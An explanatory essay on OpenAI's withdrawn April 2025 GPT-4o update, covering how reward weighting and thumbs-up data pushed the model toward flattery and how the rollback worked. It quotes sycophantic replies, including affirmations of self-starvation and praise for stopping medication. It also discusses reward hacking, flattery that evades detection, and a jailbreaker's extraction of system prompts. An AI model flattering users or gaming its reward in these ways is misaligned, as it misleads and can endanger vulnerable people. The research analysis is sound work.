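# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025: product metrics, behavior policy and who decides a model's character

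## How does a ChatGPT model get its character?

In the spring of 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI replaced it with an updated version that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI had a public document telling its models not to flatter people. Some of its expert testers had also warned that the new version felt slightly off, but real users in a trial liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a detailed account from 2 May, the company launched because of the users' reaction. When users' reactions conflict with a written policy, who decides how the model behaves? The answer depends a good deal on how OpenAI makes a model and checks it before release.

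Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user beyond what truth or the user's interest supports. The simplest form is factual agreement. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that would otherwise answer "Canberra" agrees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy includes this echoing of mistaken beliefs among the possible harms. Sycophantic praise, such as calling a user's clumsy poem brilliant, is harder to identify because it can't be checked against a reference book. In emotional validation, the model endorses a user's feeling or the conclusion the user draws from it. For example, it tells someone furious about a friend's late reply that the anger is justified and that the friend was never worth the trouble. This form is probably the hardest to test for, because some sympathy would be fine and each sentence of the answer might be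 defensible on its own.

### Training on weighted signals

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no consistent manner. Its manner and habits come from post-training, which OpenAI describes as two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model respond to a prompt and rates the responses with scores called reward signals. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

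Several signals operate at once. In choosing them, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written policy, and whether users like them. The company adds a sentence that matters for everything that follows: "The set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior we get." It gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

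total reward = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + …

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight on that signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dry, accurate answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for friendliness, while a warmer, vaguer one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and friendliness 0.2, the dry answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.72. If both weights are 0.5, the warm answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Training would then push the model toward warmer, vaguer answers, even though nobody has announced that accuracy matters less. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides part of the model's character, whether or not they think of the job that way.

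OpenAI regularly repeats post-training on models already in use. Between GPT-4o's arrival in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the May 2025 account, it released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into a single model, and evaluate it for launch.

### Four reviews before launch

The May 2025 account lists four kinds of review. One is offline evaluation, which runs the model on a fixed set of prompts before real users see it. OpenAI had such tests for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. These tests also help to narrow down candidate models. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that engineers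 built many candidates for the April update, each from a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

Expert staff also talk with each new model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". They assess whether its responses feel helpful and respectful and fit the values in the written policy. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who have internalized that policy, and concedes that the work involves taste as well as judgment. In April 2025 the check was the job of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, headed by Joanne Jang. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this team had over the years helped turn ChatGPT's cautious, robotic voice into that of a warm and empathetic friend. Because its members had no general objection to warmth, their doubts about a model being too warm carry some weight.

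Most of OpenAI's safety evaluations test whether a malicious user could get direct help in causing harm. Others look at answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI adds tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These models also undergo red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behavior. The extra checks would not seem to apply to a personality update to a model that had been in use for almost a year.

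The last review is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their behavior with that of users on the old one. OpenAI runs the test once it has done its safety checks and believes the new version is an improvement. It measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

The account describes only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a bad result could by rule stop a release. But OpenAI used the tests it had for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Managers could delay a model over poor offline scores, disappointing A/B results or a vibe check that raised concerns, but they had no stated obligation to do so. After the April episode, the company promised to introduce such an obligation for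 behavior problems.

The reviews also differed in what they could detect. An A/B test of this kind records whether people like a model and keep using it, and the offline tests were a proxy for usefulness. Among the reviews of ordinary conversation, only the vibe check had people compare the model's overall manner with the written policy, and it produced an opinion with no score to compare with the other results.

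### The Model Spec

That policy is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and a much longer one in February 2025. The rule against flattery predated the April update. *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, a report in The Decoder on the February version, already mentioned OpenAI's wish for a less sycophantic ChatGPT in its headline. When the update went out, the version in force was OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April, published two weeks earlier.

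OpenAI gives each rule in the document a level of authority. Platform rules bind everyone. Below them are instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines have the least authority, and a model may set them aside because of context alone. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. The section "Don't be sycophantic" has user-level authority, so a developer or user can switch that default off, but only by asking explicitly. A model may flatter a user who asks for flattery, but it breaks the rule if it drifts into flattery because the user seems to enjoy it. A year later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained the reasoning, describing user-level defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity as anchors for trust.

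The passage starts from the premise that sycophancy erodes trust and that the assistant exists to help users, not to agree with them all the time. On objective questions, the facts should stay the same however the user phrases the question. If users state their own view, the model may acknowledge it or sympathize with the reasons for it, but should not change position merely to agree. On subjective matters, such as critiquing someone's work, OpenAI wants the model to give constructive feedback as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

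Worked examples follow, each with acceptable and unacceptable replies. In one, a user asks about a definition of the US electoral college and says the definition seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects a reply that calls the definition great and suggests no changes, and another that agrees with the complaint but offers nothing useful. The acceptable reply calls the definition accurate and short, then suggests what a fuller definition could include.

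Another user submits a haiku about a hotel room and a late McDonald's meal. The unacceptable reply praises its vivid imagery and never mentions that the poem lacks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The acceptable reply praises the poem at greater length, suggests a sensory detail, mentions the missing pattern while calling that perfectly fine for a modern haiku, and ends by calling the poem unique and evocative. The replies differ in substance by a couple of sentences, so a quick reader or a crude automatic test could easily rate the wrong one higher.

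The passage covers emotional validation in less detail. The closest example is in the neighboring section on lying, where a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI forbids the comforting answer that she surely will if he is sorry, and refers readers to the sycophancy rule. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI asks for warmth. The model should share the excitement of a user who has just got into law school, show curiosity, and be hopeful without giving false hope. A model can be both warm and restrained, but one that learns the warmth more thoroughly than the restraint will become sycophantic.

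### From the document to the model

For a published rule to change a model, OpenAI has to turn it into example responses for fine-tuning, a reward signal, or a test whose result somebody acts on. It can also put instructions in the system prompt, text that the company places ahead of a conversation to steer the model, but the habits from training remain. In the 2026 essay, OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says that its main readers are human. Anyone at the company may propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Their approval does not determine how much weight each sentence gets in training.

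The same essay explains why models depart from the *Model Spec*. Training may lag behind a new version. It can also accidentally teach a model behavior that conflicts with the document, which OpenAI says it treats as a serious bug. No training process covers every situation, and a model may learn to produce the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in unfamiliar cases. In the April 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI already acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it.

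*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation of the episode, says that the company starts from the principles in the Model Spec and teaches models to apply them partly through user signals such as thumbs ratings. This works as long as users reward the behavior the policy asks for. If they reward something else, the model learns that instead, and the written policy cannot correct the ratings. OpenAI then needs another signal to counteract them or a test that detects the problem.

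OpenAI had begun to develop such a test. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) describes a set of difficult prompts for checking how well models followed each principle in the Model Spec. Early results showed a clear improvement over OpenAI's best system of May 2024, though the company judged that there was still plenty of room for more. But its checks before deploying the April update included no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, so the people who made the launch decision had no score for how well the model followed the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

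### Return rates as a measure of success

At the end of March 2025, OpenAI reported in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that size, a fault that affects one user in a thousand reaches half a million people. The audience was growing fast. In August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it was on track to reach 700 million (quoted in Willison, 2025).

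Turley oversaw the April update. He had joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after working at Dropbox and Instacart, to help develop products that would make money, and was on the team that released ChatGPT later that year. Reuters identified him as ChatGPT's head of product when he testified at Google's antitrust trial the week the update launched (*OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial*, 2025).

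Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track, among other things, how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. OpenAI had started as a research laboratory, where a project succeeded if its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues did not see why it should matter whether anyone used ChatGPT. The product team thought it mattered a great deal. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

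OpenAI defended the measure in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025. The company said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for most uses of a chatbot, and a return rate is harder to inflate with idle scrolling than a count of minutes. But a return rate is still an engagement metric: it measures how much people use a product and doesn't show why they return. A user's return counts the same whether the model sorted out their tax form or praises all their ideas.

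According to the May 2025 account, usage patterns in the A/B test help decide which candidate is released. The account does not list them among the training signals. In the April update, thumbs ratings were part of the training reward and later part of the evidence that the result was good. A bias in what users like could therefore enter the model during training and then count in its favor during testing.

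## What did the April 2025 update do, and how was it withdrawn?

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's launch-day report, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), says OpenAI published no benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called the new version "super engaging".

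The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* is three sentences long. In it, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had become better at choosing when to save memories (notes about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next) and at solving problems in science and mathematics, and that "subtle changes" to its responses made it more proactive. A week later OpenAI admitted that the notes had contained too little information, and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

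On launch day, Altman agreed in a post that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping praise on someone, and promised a fix, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025).

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend while complaints grew on social media. Altman posted again on Sunday 27 April (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025), writing that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He also thought parts of it were very good, and he promised some fixes that day and others during the week (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, 2025).

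Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the teams behind ChatGPT gathering that day in an impromptu war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. The rollback took around 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day. By OpenAI's dates, most people had the update for between three and five days, rather than the 48 hours PC Gamer reported.

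OpenAI published its first explanation on that Tuesday, 29 April, and the longer account on Friday 2 May.

### What the model wrote to people

Many of the examples that spread that weekend were tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, asked about his own IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. VentureBeat (2025) reported on 28 April that the model put him "easily in the 130–145 range" and added that comparing him to most people almost insulted the quality of his mind.

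Other testers pretended to be ill. One feigned an eating disorder, told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating this. The model's affirmations included one about "the clean burn of hunger". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the exchange to Bloomberg. An X account critical of AI, @AISafetyMemes, posted a prompt in which the speaker claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. In the reply, which VentureBeat reprinted, ChatGPT thanked the speaker for their trust and said it was "proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

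Accounts of that last exchange changed as it spread. VentureBeat presented it as an example prompt, and later described its author as someone pretending to have paranoid delusions. PC Gamer, which took the story from The Verge, wrote that "apparently one user" had told the model these things, which made a critic's test sound like a real conversation with someone who was ill. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a similar case, in which a person on Reddit said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication, telling them "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on the case, and the quote alone isn't enough to tell whether the person was ill, joking or testing the model.

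The reply to a staged prompt is decent evidence of how the model would have treated someone who meant every word, since the model receives the same text either way, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Screenshots also can't show how often the model gave such replies. People post the most absurd answer they get, the same question can produce a different reply on a second try, and a cropped image may leave out earlier messages that influenced the answer.

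Reports from ordinary use are less extreme. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recounts asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer" and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. The writer Tim Urban pasted in the latest chapters of his manuscript and came away feeling like Mark Twain, Nolan reports. These reports are more useful for judging the update than the cereal cafe example, because both writers wanted an opinion they could use. The Model Spec prescribes constructive criticism for exactly this kind of request. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

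A Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat described a friend who was asking ChatGPT for help with a troubled relationship. The user wrote that ChatGPT had once been pretty good at this, but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. Nobody can check this second-hand account, but it fits what OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May: besides flattering people, the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

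### The emergency fix

The system prompt, which precedes every conversation, was the quickest thing OpenAI could change, because editing it takes no retraining. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, so the developer Simon Willison compared versions that a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator had gotten the model to reveal before and after the change.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation and to "try to match the user's vibe". The new prompt dropped that passage and instructed the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

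The main cause of the flattery was the training, in which OpenAI had given users' ratings too much influence. Comparing the two versions of the prompt made it easy to suspect the old line instead, and OpenAI's own staff encouraged that suspicion. On Monday McLaughlin wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison also presented the old line as the cause at first. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not to blame, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. Because the line was already there under earlier versions of the model, it can't by itself explain a sudden jump in flattery on 25 April, though it may have made a newly flattering model worse.

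A new instruction can still help because a language model produces each word based on all the text before it, including the system prompt. A sentence against flattery therefore makes flattering words somewhat less likely. But the habit is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text, and a prompt doesn't change them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said during the rollback that once training has made a model sycophantic, nobody can simply switch the behavior off.

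The instruction also depends on the judgment it is meant to correct. A model told to avoid "ungrounded" flattery still has to decide which praise is grounded. If training has taught it to treat an ordinary outline as a game-changer, it can call the outline a game-changer and still follow the prompt as it understands it. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, took questions on Reddit in the hours after the rollback. According to a second report by VentureBeat (2025), she said that system prompts were too blunt a tool for behavior as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully, and that OpenAI was relying more on changes to training. Adler had a further worry, which applies to retraining as well. He told Goldman that a developer who tries to teach a model not to flatter may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

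There is little evidence of how well the new prompt worked. OpenAI later wrote that the change was meant to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly, while McLaughlin said on the day of the change only that the model should be "slightly better". Neither gave a figure. VentureBeat dated the post about radio signals to Monday, after the change. If the exchange also took place that day, the new prompt did not prevent one of the worst replies on record, but the screenshot may well have been older.

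ChatGPT's custom instructions feature lets users write standing requests such as "be critical". In its post of 29 April, OpenAI recommended the feature to people who disliked the default personality. One X user quoted by VentureBeat had already complained that the updated model was ignoring custom instructions. This is a single complaint, but it is what one would expect if the model's sycophancy was strong enough to compete with instructions, whoever wrote them.

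### What the rollback restored

In both of its explanations, OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version with more balanced behavior or responses, but it did not identify the version. In the first, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised better training, more testing by users and a choice of personalities. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that some of its own testers had found the model slightly off. It called the launch "the wrong call" and explained how it had made the decision.

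Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that the withdrawn update was called HH inside OpenAI, and that the company replaced it with GG, a version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead identifies the replacement as a version dated November 2024. The Times account is more credible. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and OpenAI said it had returned to the "previous" version, which fits release notes that date the last GPT-4o update before April to 27 March.

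GG, the fallback, was also a model that people liked in direct comparisons. OpenAI had introduced it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, better at coding and at following detailed instructions, and slightly more concise, with fewer emojis. Willison (2025) noted at the time, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

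GG was also one of the models Altman had complained about. His Sunday post referred to the "last couple" of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Because each update combines many adjustments in a single model, the company could not remove GG's flattery and keep its coding ability without training a new version. OpenAI was in a hurry, so it accepted some flattery to keep those gains.

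There is only indirect evidence of how much milder GG was. Complaints surged with HH, and OpenAI called the older version more balanced. A milder fault is also easier to live with and harder to notice. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy that week because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". VentureBeat's second report quoted his warning about more skillful flattery by future models. The warning also applies, to a lesser degree, to GG, which hundreds of millions of people went back to using without much protest. The release notes record only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, an edit to its instructions for generating images.

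Some of the behaviour blamed on the withdrawn version appeared before its release. In March, weeks earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. In their view, the chatbot knew them better than any human did and was helping them uncover deep truths about the cosmos. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had brought this "new behaviour" to the company's attention. Since GG came out only on 27 March, many of those conversations probably took place with a still older version.

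The same is true of some of the gravest cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his death, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March. Other people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe kept using the chatbot for many hours a day through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. For most of that time, the default model was one OpenAI had chosen to keep.

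## How can thumbs-up data make a model flatter its users?

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the flattery to an update that combined several training changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model toward sycophancy once they were combined. The only change it described in any detail was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favor more agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it broadly increased sycophancy.

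On this account, a restraint weakened while a new signal pushed the model toward agreement. Both effects are plausible, and research from outside OpenAI shows how each could happen. It is harder to say how much each contributed in April 2025.

### From a click to a reward

Users choose whether and when to rate a chatbot's response, and they often do it before they can know whether the advice was any good. Some of the best public figures on such ratings come from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a response. The hearts are concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people bond with the chatbot, and users often give one to end a conversation warmly. OpenAI's account has no such figures for ChatGPT,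 and a thumbs-up probably expresses a little less warmth than a heart.

Each click applies to only one response, so developers typically use clicks to train a second model, called a reward model, that predicts them. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label for whether the user left a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled them until they made up 10% of the data. The reward model estimates the probability that a user would give a heart to a given response, including one that no user has seen.

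The reward model also reproduces any biases in the clicks. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this made only a marginal difference, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's predictions serve as the reward signal. This process doesn't distinguish between a response that scores well because it helped someone and one that scores well because it contains a pleasant phrase. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for predicted hearts, their model began ending its responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without providing more of what the score was supposed to measure.

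Han and colleagues also ran a nearly controlled test of adding a click signal to an existing mix of training signals. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Helpfulness scores fell in both cases, more so with the larger weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in each. The most visible change was in tone, which became "more positive and bubbly".

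The helpfulness and safety rewards fell even though nobody had reduced their weights. Han and colleagues explain that effort spent raising the heart score leaves less for the other goals. This is the closest public parallel to OpenAI's claim that new signals weakened its primary one, although the experiment measured hearts and general helpfulness rather than sycophancy.

Testing might also miss the problem. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave in A/B tests. Counting hearts is therefore hardly an independent check on a model trained to raise that score. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to decide on releases only alongside tests of factuality, helpfulness and safety, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone.

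### When does a reward increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a precise condition. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training a model against a reward learned from people's judgments. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the response's reward, and let β be the optimization strength, meaning how far training may move the model away from its starting point in pursuit of reward. Then:

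change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ average of e^(βr)

Both quantities on the right are calculated over responses from the starting model. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Training makes the model more sycophantic when, among the answers it already gives, the agreeing ones tend to have higher values of e^(βr), which grows rapidly with the reward r.

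If optimization is weak, the formula simplifies to approximately β × Cov(A, r). Sycophancy then rises whenever this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward r than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few extremely well-rewarded agreeable answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

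An example with invented numbers shows how the weights come in. Suppose a starting model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the rest of the time. The primary reward scores agreement 2 points below correction, while the thumbs reward scores it 3 points above. The two weights add up to 1, and the optimization strength is also 1. If all agreeing answers score the same, and all correcting answers do too, the exact formula becomes a rule about odds:

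weighted gap = (primary weight × −2) + (thumbs weight × 3)

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(weighted gap)

Before training, the odds that the model agrees are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. With no weight on thumbs ratings, the gap is −2, so training multiplies the odds by e^(−2), about 0.14. The new odds are 0.058, so the model agrees about 5% of the time.

| Weight on thumbs | Weighted gap | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training |
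|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.65 | 41% |

Training makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start if the weight on thumbs data is below 0.4, and more sycophantic if the weight is above that. But users never see the starting model, so they compare an update with the previous version. If that version put no weight on thumbs and the new one has a weight of 0.3, the share of answers that agree with the user rises from one in twenty to one in five. Users would certainly notice that change, even though the combined reward still favors correction.

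The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can add up. Suppose a different new signal, perhaps for up-to-date information, scores agreement and correction equally. At a weight of 0.3, it leaves 0.7 for the primary reward, so the gap shrinks to −1.4 and agreement rises from 5% to 10%. With both new signals at 0.3 each, the primary reward's weight falls to 0.4, the gap becomes +0.1 and agreement reaches 32%. Neither signal alone pushes agreement above the model's starting rate of 30%, but together they do. OpenAI has not said whether its rewards combine like this, but the pattern matches its description of changes that looked beneficial individually.

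Stronger optimization magnifies whichever tendency is already there. At a strength of 4, a thumbs weight of 0.5 would produce agreement 76% of the time, while a weight of 0.3 would reduce it to 5%. At a strength of 1 and a thumbs weight of 0.5, the simplified formula gives about 40% agreement, close to the true 41%. But with no weight on thumbs it gives minus 12%, which is impossible.

The shift also depends on how often the model agreed before training. In the yes-or-no case, its size is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. A model that almost never agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives training very little agreement to amplify. The same model might answer yes or no when asked whether a manuscript is brilliant, so the same bias in the reward can shift its answers much more. This may partly explain why the complaints in April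 were mostly about praise and validation, with few about wrong facts.

### Where the bias in the reward comes from

Optimization amplifies a preference for agreement that must first come from people's judgments. Shapira and colleagues analyze the common case in which a reward model learns from people choosing between two answers. The model can learn to favor agreement or correction only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that people pick the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can represent people's choices accurately, it favors agreement exactly when this average is positive.

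A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make a reward model score agreement higher on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, about −0.09, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. Strong distaste for absurd flattery could therefore offset a widespread mild liking for agreement, provided the data contains enough absurd flattery.

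Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. A user with a misconception may take agreement for accuracy, whereas a neutral rater may not share the misconception. They did not test this conjecture. If they are right, thumbs ratings are especially prone to the bias, because the person who clicks is always the person who wrote the prompt.

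Researchers tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint of a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged a previous answer by asking whether the model was sure.

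The researchers then used the scores to predict behavior. They had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. A larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

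None of this involved OpenAI's models or thumbs data. But the public reward models favored the correction on most prompts, which fits OpenAI's description of a primary signal that generally kept sycophancy under control. A reward that favors the correction on most prompts but not all would have weak spots even without thumbs data.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the invented example, with half the weight on thumbs, a penalty of 0.5 points would bring agreement back from 41% to 30%. But a developer would need to detect agreement reliably, and people often imply their beliefs through tone or framing, which makes it hard to tell a neutral reply from a soft endorsement. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

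### Why Meta's researchers kept thumbs out of direct training

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the goal of making it more engaging. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions correlated well with the team's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators. Although the team wanted to increase engagement, it concluded that these user signals were unsuitable for direct optimization in reinforcement learning because a model could exploit them too easily.

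Two of the problems came from when users gave ratings. Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and waited for a concrete answer before clicking, so the thumbs predictor learned to score long answers above questions. A question would often be the better reply to someone who says they want to stop taking a medication. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to associate these pleasantries with approval. Nie and colleagues write that this reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT.

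Thumbs-up data can teach a model to flatter users who haven't asked for flattery and may not even like it. For example, a user who is grateful for a good recipe may say goodbye and then click thumbs-up on the model's last message. The reward goes to the farewell instead of the recipe, so the model learns to repeat any flattery in the farewell.

The predictors could also use other shortcuts. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed a lot between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer. It could also attribute satisfaction the user had expressed earlier in the conversation to the latest response. Nie and colleagues do not report how much each bias mattered, and they say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question. Han and colleagues,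 also at Meta, had trained directly on predicted hearts and considered the results promising as long as developers balanced the rewards carefully.

Nie and colleagues kept the thumbs and continuation predictions in a weaker role. The model writes several answers, the scores help select the best one, and the developers fine-tune the model on it. This limits the damage because the model learns from selected answers and isn't continuously rewarded for finding whatever raises the score.

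Version 12 of the same model failed for a different reason, which Meta's team describes as overfitting of the reward model. The team routinely checks how often a reward model prefers a new version's answers to the old version's. On conversations from real users, version 12 won 70.7% of the time, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions, but on conversations from internal testers it won only 43.7%. Training had pushed the model toward answers that the reward model could no longer score reliably. In the live test, measures of how deeply users engaged and how many engaged fell by 2.9% and barely changed, respectively. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

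In that case the A/B test caught the problem, because users liked version 12 less. Sycophancy is harder to catch this way. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the April update, so a developer watching for a drop in engagement would have seen nothing wrong.
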